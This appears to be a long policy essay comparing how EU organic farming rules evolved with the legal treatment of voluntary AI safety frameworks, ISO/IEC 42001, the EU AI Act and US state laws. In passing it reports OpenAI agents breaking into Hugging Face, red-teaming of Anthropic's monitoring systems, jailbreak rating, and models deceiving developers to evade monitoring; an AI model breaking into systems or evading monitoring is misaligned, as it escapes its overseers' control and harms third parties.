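The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 20 October 2026 to update the EU's rules on organic farming. According to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to update rules on organic farming* (2026), the additional requirements for the EU organic logo include living soil, animal welfare and processing methods. Americans have been fighting over the first two. EU rules generally require organic crops to grow in soil connected to the ground below, so a hydroponic tomato that counts as organic in the United States would not qualify for the logo.

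The negotiators also deleted a clause that would have allowed the logo on products in which less than 5% of the ingredients came from outside the EU and did not meet the additional requirements. The clause would have covered, for example, a European muesli with a few American raisins.

Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 486 votes to 39, with 140 abstentions. On 4 December, less than four weeks before recognition was due to expire, Agroinformacion's *Enfado tras prolongar la UE hasta 2036 las importaciones ecológicas* (2026) reported that the Council still had to formally adopt it. The Spanish farmers' union LA UNIÓ Llauradora complained that foreign producers could go on selling food as organic in Europe for another ten years without following exactly the same rules as European farmers.

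Twenty-six months after the judgment, the EU had almost finished changing a few articles, even with a deadline to meet. IFOAM's 1982 standard, by contrast, was valid for only two years, after which members could vote on a new one. But slow change has advantages for people who have to build barns and sign supply contracts. The Brussels Times reported that Camilla Laureti, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, wanted a stable framework that legislators would not have to keep reopening.

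The organic associations took part in all this as one interested group among several. The judges decided what the law meant, the Commission chose which articles to reopen, and ministers and members of the Parliament settled the text. Many details that matter on a farm never reach ministers or the Parliament, because the Commission can change them through secondary legislation after hearing its expert group. Its December 2025 roadmap, for example, includes reviews of how densely farmers may stock poultry and how much outdoor space pigs need.

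### Australia without a domestic organic law

Australia offers a way to separate the effects of law from those of certification. Exporters there must meet a government standard, but *Comparing sustainability claims with assurance in organic agriculture standards* (Ascui, Farmery and Gale, 2020) describes a domestic market that was entirely voluntary. Private associations wrote the standards, and the only legal protection for the word "organic" was general consumer law against false or misleading claims. The case matters because Australia had 53% of the world's certified organic farmland.

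Australia's private standards also turned to checklists, which suggests that the law was not the main cause. Ascui and colleagues searched the websites of Australia's two main standard-setters and of IFOAM for environmental claims. Two of the researchers then independently checked each organisation's standard for requirements that supported those claims and for ways to verify them.

| Subject | Requirements in the standard | Means of verification |
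|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chemicals and genetically modified organisms | All three | Clear in all three |
| Water use | All three | Partial in all three |
| Soil health | All three | Partial in the two Australian standards |
| Biodiversity | All three | None |
| Animal welfare | All three | None |

An inspector who visits an Australian farm will still notice sick animals or bare soil. But the standards don't specify what evidence to ask for, so two inspectors could reach different conclusions. Padel and colleagues found much the same gap in EU law. It seems to exist because things like animal health and soil condition are hard to audit, whoever writes the standard.

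The comparison is imperfect because IFOAM accredited both Australian certification schemes, and many Australian farmers export, so foreign laws have influenced what they do at home. Still, it suggests that once the movement sold food to strangers through certified supply chains, it would have ended up with checklists even if governments had stayed out. But Australian associations kept control over the definition of organic, while European ones lost it to legislators.

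Not all organic associations were satisfied with having no legal definition of "organic". Without one, a regulator who wants to stop an uncertified seller from using the word has to show that the claim misleads shoppers. Australian Organic, one of the two associations that Ascui and colleagues studied, has campaigned for a compulsory domestic standard but had not obtained one by the end of 2024.

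## Which voluntary AI safety standards exist, and who writes them?

When European officials began drafting an organic law, IFOAM could give them a finished text. Legislators who want AI safety rules can draw on four main voluntary sources: individual companies' safety frameworks, reports from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, a US government guide to risk management, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

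### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found twelve companies with published frameworks, so by its count at least eight of the twenty signatories had not yet kept the promise. The commitments carry no legal penalty.

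The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the basic structure that most frameworks share. A company identifies the main risks and sets capability thresholds. It then tests whether a model has reached a threshold, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm.

The company also judges its own results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

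A framework can still affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Early evidence suggested that its next model might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But OpenAI's agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company might have paused training even without the framework.

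Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework between February and July 2026, and the current one is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Until February, the framework committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

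Nobody certifies that a developer follows its framework, although some developers invite outsiders to examine parts of their work. In 2026 METR reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. These reviews can be rigorous, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

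### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to a trade association for safety. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes it as an industry-supported non-profit that works on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. To join, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

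Since April 2025 the Forum has published technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks. The reports describe current practice and recommend methods, but they do not set minimum requirements. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The Forum does not certify that members follow their frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest text, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, comes closer to a technical standard. It presents a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score each jailbreak on the amount and range of capability it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Organic inspectors need the same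 kind of agreement, because a certificate means little if the result depends on which inspector visits the farm.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations of every kind. The framework is voluntary, but it is not a private standard. It lists desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. These outcomes include an inventory of the organisation's AI systems and a procedure for retiring them safely, both of which appear in a NIST table that matches the outcomes to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. The framework does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

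The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that NIST's framework has no official certification like the one for ISO/IEC 42001. A customer usually has to rely on a company's own account of how it uses the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names NIST's framework as an influence, along with ISO/IEC 42001 and METR's early proposal for safety frameworks.

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. National standards bodies take part in the drafting through a joint technical committee, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, from a frontier developer to a bank with a customer-service chatbot. An organisation that applies it must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself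 and correct the faults it finds.

Private certification bodies check compliance. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, though the largest companies' certificates cover only parts of their AI operations. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted the text unchanged. This obliged the standards bodies of 34 countries to make it a national standard by September, but companies in those countries still don't have to follow it.

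### What could an inspector check?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover people who use the company's products and people who steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anthropic itself plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. These include classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges.

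An inspector with access to Anthropic's systems could confirm that the classifiers are running, that the company controls which trusted users may bypass them, and that it pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The inspector could also compare how an old and a new classifier handle the same jailbreaks. But the policy contains no standard set of jailbreaks and no pass mark, so two inspectors could disagree about whether the protection had improved. They would also have to decide what makes an argument strong and how large an increase in risk is significant. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

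Anthropic's procedural promises are easier to check. It promises a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can verify from the publication dates. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A dairy inspector with the same remit could confirm that a farmer kept treatment records without checking whether the cows had received too many antibiotics.

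Outside experts may also review the substance of a risk report, an arrangement that Anthropic calls an experiment. The policy requires this review if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable.

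The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. The standard requires an organisation to assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result, use it in its risk assessment, and repeat the exercise at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.

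An auditor can ask for the document and check its date, whether it covers misuse, and whether the company updated it before a major release. But the auditor cannot use the standard to decide whether the remaining risk is too high, because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two companies find that their chatbots give dangerous chemical advice in 2% of attempts. One has a limit of 1% and delays its release, while the other has a limit of 5% and goes ahead. Both could keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures and broke no law.

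ISO/IEC 42001 also has an annex of recommended controls, such as logging what a system does, but an organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. It is thus a management standard, like ISO 14001 for the environment. Organic law gives inspectors more to check against, because it sets limits, such as the one on antibiotics, that no farmer can change.

### How do the writers compare with IFOAM?

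| | IFOAM in the late 1980s | Frontier Model Forum and its members | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Organic associations in dozens of countries | A few large AI companies | National standards bodies |
| Main motive | Define organic farming and protect its name | Manage severe risks and share methods | Give organisations a common way to manage AI |
| Drafting | A committee drafts and members vote | Companies draft, sometimes with public comment | National experts draft and national bodies vote |
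| Agreement | Broad on crops, weak on livestock | On the parts of a framework, not on acceptable risk | On management, not on a safe result |
| Certification before a law | Yes, in several countries | No, only occasional outside reviews | Yes, by private certification bodies |

IFOAM's members mostly represented many small producers, none of whom could change the definition of "organic" alone. A frontier developer, by contrast, can rewrite its own framework without asking anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version with a list of changes, so outsiders can object, but they have no vote. The Forum is somewhat more open, since it wrote the jailbreak scale with its members and is accepting public comments until 21 December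 2026, though it will decide with its members which comments to adopt.

The commercial motives differ more. Organic farmers earn a premium for following their standard, while an AI developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose customers to a faster rival. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the organic premium because it reassures nervous corporate customers. But a company earns the certificate by managing risks in an orderly way, even if its model is no safer than its competitors' models.

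Developers also agree less about what they are defining. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists unfinished work that includes standard methods for assessing capabilities, ways to test whether safeguards work, and the question of how much risk is acceptable in return for AI's benefits. The Forum wants the public to help settle that last question. IFOAM's 1982 standard had gaps too, but a national association could fill them for all its members, whereas each AI developer fills the gaps in its own framework.

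None of these texts is at the stage the IFOAM standard had reached by the late 1980s. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest as an institution, since it has international backing and working certifiers, and its rules on auditing are much fuller than IFOAM's were. But it lacks an equivalent of IFOAM's crop rules, a shared description of the practices that justify the claim made for the product. The safety frameworks do deal with the dangers of the most capable models, but they resemble the separate rulebooks that organic associations had before 1980. The Forum's reports have begun to bring these frameworks together, though the reports are closer to IFOAM's 1977 list of principles than to its first standard.

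### Can the industry write the rules by itself?

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards are the best available way to govern AI, although not an ideal one. They want standards from open bodies that include companies, researchers and civil society, so their case fits ISO better than a single company's framework. They say critics should compare such standards with real governments rather than with a perfect regulator. Lawmakers who choose a bad technical rule force everyone to follow it. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave the police a way to read messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious flaws, and the government dropped it within a few years.

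Voluntary standards, by contrast, have to win users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Mueller and Yoo add that the people who write voluntary standards know the technology, can revise their work quickly and can reach users in many countries. They concede that industry may capture the process and that companies may ignore the standards, but think better-designed standards bodies and some government support can keep these problems manageable.

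The Wi-Fi example is less helpful for safety because users notice a slow connection but can't tell whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined terrorist. Safety is therefore a credence quality, like the treatment of a dairy cow. Companies may compete to publish the most reassuring document rather than to build the strongest safeguards. Even simple disclosures have been uneven. Gupta (2024) points out in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* that Meta described the training data for its first Llama model but not for the second.

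Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also wants the industry to write the rules, but with the force of law behind them. Thomas's template is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and it can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can overrule it. Thomas calls the Frontier Model Forum an early version of such a body, without legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. In April 2026 every major frontier developer belonged to the Forum except xAI, which was not required to join.

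Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require companies above a certain size to join the Forum, and would create an agency to supervise it. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the agency could suspend them afterwards. The law would also protect members from antitrust claims, which competitors might otherwise face if they agreed on how long to test their models.

A weakness of Thomas's plan is that an AI body might have only a dozen member companies, each rich, politically powerful and with a seat on the board, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas would add independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene, and argues that officials can watch twelve companies more closely than three thousand. That is plausible, but the plan would depend on the agency standing up to some of the largest companies in the world.

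Anthropic's conduct supports Thomas's view that compulsion is needed. The company dropped its unilateral promise because of competition, and it now says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. IFOAM couldn't compel anyone either. The 1991 regulation introduced legal compulsion, but only for people who wanted to call their food organic.

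## How have laws already used voluntary AI safety standards?

The EU and several American states have given voluntary AI safety standards some legal force, mostly since 2024. Their laws usually attach legal effects to a text that someone else writes, such as a standards committee, a group of experts or the company that has to follow it. None of them has done what the Council did in 1991, when it wrote one set of organic rules into a regulation binding everyone who uses the word "organic".

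Lawmakers have made uneven use of the six ways to legal force:

| Way to legal force | Use for AI safety standards |
|---|---|
| Copying into a statute | California copied the usual headings of safety frameworks, but not what the companies had written under them |
| Reference in a statute | California, New York and Illinois bind a company to its own framework |
| Presumption of conformity | The EU AI Act offers it to companies that follow harmonised standards |
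| Safe harbour | Texas gives a defence to some companies that follow NIST's guidance |
| Reasonable care | Courts could compare a developer's conduct with published frameworks |
| Public purchasing | A public buyer can ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |

The Texas defence is narrow. A company can use it if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Courts and public buyers may become more influential, but neither has yet set a rule for frontier developers as a group.

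### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include programs that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts and medical devices. For example, the maker of a hiring program must use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or how to test it.

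European legislators have left such details to standards bodies since 1985. In February 2026 the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Harmonised standards, which give detail to an EU law, go through these steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. It sent its first AI request to CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, in 2023, before the Act was final, and a revised one in 2025.
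2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts. For AI they work in a joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they don't write the text or vote.
3. The national bodies publish each draft for comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. It has chosen to use its own staff for this, rather than the outside consultants it often hires for other products.
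5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Once this is done, the maker of the hiring program can point to the standard when an official questions its accuracy tests. Without a standard, the company has to argue from the Act's general wording, and a cautious company will pay lawyers to guess what officials will accept. An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that the program falls short. In most of these cases, including hiring, the company does the checking itself, so the presumption often rests on a first-party check, unlike an organic certificate.

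Under the Commission's checklist for the fourth step, tests must be reproducible, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. None of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish would come close to meeting these criteria.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with the amount of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and that the Official Journal did not yet reference any AI standard under the Act.

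The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, which already had certifiers and certified companies, could cover that requirement. It concluded that the two texts differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in what a management system was for. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks in the light of its own objectives, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 has therefore been writing a separate quality management standard, which in October 2025 became the first of the draft standards for the Act to go out for public comment.

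As the legal deadlines approached, the Commission presented a package of simpler digital rules in November 2025, as reported in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission proposed that the obligations for high-risk AI start some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. The legislators kept the final deadlines but dropped the link to the standards.

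The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply six days after it entered into force.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
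| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay means that a job applicant rejected by a badly tested program in early 2027 won't have the protection the Act originally promised by then. The effect can outlast the delay, because systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design.

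Since the new dates are fixed, companies will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do this, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it might issue guidance in the meantime. Common specifications would make AI law more like organic law, in which the EU itself writes and amends the technical annexes.

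This work concerns only high-risk systems. The Commission's request doesn't cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so even a complete set of these standards would not define when a frontier model is safe enough to release.

### Who gets to see the drafts?

An organic farmer in the 1980s could find out who was writing IFOAM's standards, because associations sent delegates who voted at public conferences. It is much harder to find out who writes the AI standards. According to ETUC's newsletter, all ongoing projects are confidential. CEN and CENELEC restrict their working documents to the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without permission, who said what in a meeting.

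Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large technology companies dominated the work and that the public had a right to know whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

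The European Commission replied that it had no list of the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The independents could include consultants with corporate clients, whose interests Corporate Europe Observatory wanted declared, and a head count doesn't show who has time to write the text.

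Outsiders have some influence. EU funding helps groups representing consumers, small businesses, trade unions and the environment take part in standardisation. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer group has experts in every working group, while the environmental group seems mostly to observe.

The dispute was also about whether a harmonised standard is law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts this for finished standards. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. That reading is reasonable, but it gives outsiders a right to see the text only after the main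 decisions have been made. Until then, they depend on the public comment stage.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. Corporate Europe Observatory still got part of what it wanted, because Anjinho asked for more openness from the bodies that write the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made this request public two days later. The decision came with a series of suggestions, but the Commission can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to follow them, because both are private organisations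 with their own rules.

### The general-purpose AI code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice gives the detail on legal duties that harmonised standards would otherwise provide. The AI Act puts some duties on every company that offers such a model in the EU. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

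The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and others commented on successive drafts. The experts published the final text in July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act. The Commission and the member states then approved it as an adequate way to comply.

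About two dozen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list included no large Chinese developer.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets the Act's duties. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for companies that follow harmonised standards. Signatories still benefit, because the AI Office mainly checks whether they keep to the code and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which has not signed, has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it must explain its own way of meeting them and can expect more questions.

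The safety chapter makes the familiar safety framework a more uniform document. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each such model. It must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It can't, for example, leave out manipulation on the grounds that the subject is too vague. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. But each company still proposes its own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge.

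The duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

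The Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported in November (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Some campaigners doubt that questions will be enough. Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes an open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to be ready to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing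 power and test results. The organic control system would hardly work if officials could rely only on farmers' declarations.

### California: keep the promises you publish

In the findings of its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature noted that major developers had already "voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it found that not every developer reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public, so it made reporting compulsory.

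The law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including how they set capability thresholds, when they use outside assessors, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they handle risks from models used only inside the company.

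The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain uncontrolled acts by the model or escape from human control. The definition determines what a company has to write about. The statute doesn't prohibit the company from taking such a risk or set a threshold that would stop a release.

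The law binds developers to their own promises. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every model before release, and another promises only to consider outside tests. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

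Anthropic has dealt with this by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a company that publishes ambitious goals in one document and enforceable duties in another can miss many of the goals without being fined.

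Some duties in SB 53 don't depend on what the company has promised. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model, and say how much outsiders were involved. It must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally every three months. Developers can't retaliate against employees who work on safety incidents for reporting serious dangers. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

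The definition of a critical incident is quite narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed or it leads to a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which was widely treated as a warning, would not obviously have qualified.

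Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and trivial for the biggest developers. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would hurt a company more than the fine.

### New York: a stronger bill becomes a similar law

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This rule was about results, but it left open how to measure the risk or decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace most of it.

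The replacement text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the prohibition and focuses on transparency and reporting. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as aligning the act more closely with California. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish and follow their own frameworks. They must also file a statement with the state identifying the company and its owners, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

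New York's law also gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Officials could eventually use this authority to make the companies' reports more detailed and easier to compare. It is less likely to let them set a limit on acceptable risk, since the legislature has just removed the only rule of that kind.

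### Illinois: an audit of the company's own rules

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats much of California's law almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

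The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The law doesn't require a licence or accreditation, so an accounting firm that hired a few AI safety researchers could apparently qualify, as could a specialist non-profit.

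The company must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The auditors then report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state.

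This audit requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to the organic inspection. Each year, an outside auditor will review a company's internal records and sign the result. A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which mostly requires a company to follow its own framework. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company with a lax limit could pass as easily as one with a strict limit.

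| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers offer the same models across the country. This is right about paperwork, because a company is unlikely to write separate frameworks for Illinois and California. But the standard covers only what developers must disclose and lets them decide how much risk to accept.

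### Federal officials and the missing standard

The US federal government has intervened more forcefully than any of these states, and has done so without a published standard. An executive order of June 2026 proposed a "voluntary framework" that would let officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model after a government request.

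Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the outcome as licensing in practice, though not in name. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose how the arrangement worked.

Speed is the best argument for acting this way. If officials believe that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals or power stations, they can't wait for a standards committee that has been working since 2021. The state laws would not have helped either, because they impose fines after a broken promise and give no official the power to stop a release.

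An organic control body that refuses a certificate has to identify the rule and the breach, and the farmer can then correct the problem. A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience can't look up how capable a model may be or which safeguards are sufficient. The public can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike, or whether the models that returned in July were any safer than those withdrawn in June.

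### Where AI law follows the organic path

The American state AI laws seem to have developed much as organic law did. Companies wrote voluntary rules, lawmakers found that practice was uneven, and they made part of it compulsory. The ministers who adopted the organic regulation of 1991 gave similar reasons. States also acted before Congress in both cases, although the three AI laws resemble one another far more than the twenty or so state organic laws of 1990 did. California and Illinois have also prepared for a national law by allowing the state to designate equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, which a developer can then follow instead. Illinois would accept the federal rules only if they also required independent audits.

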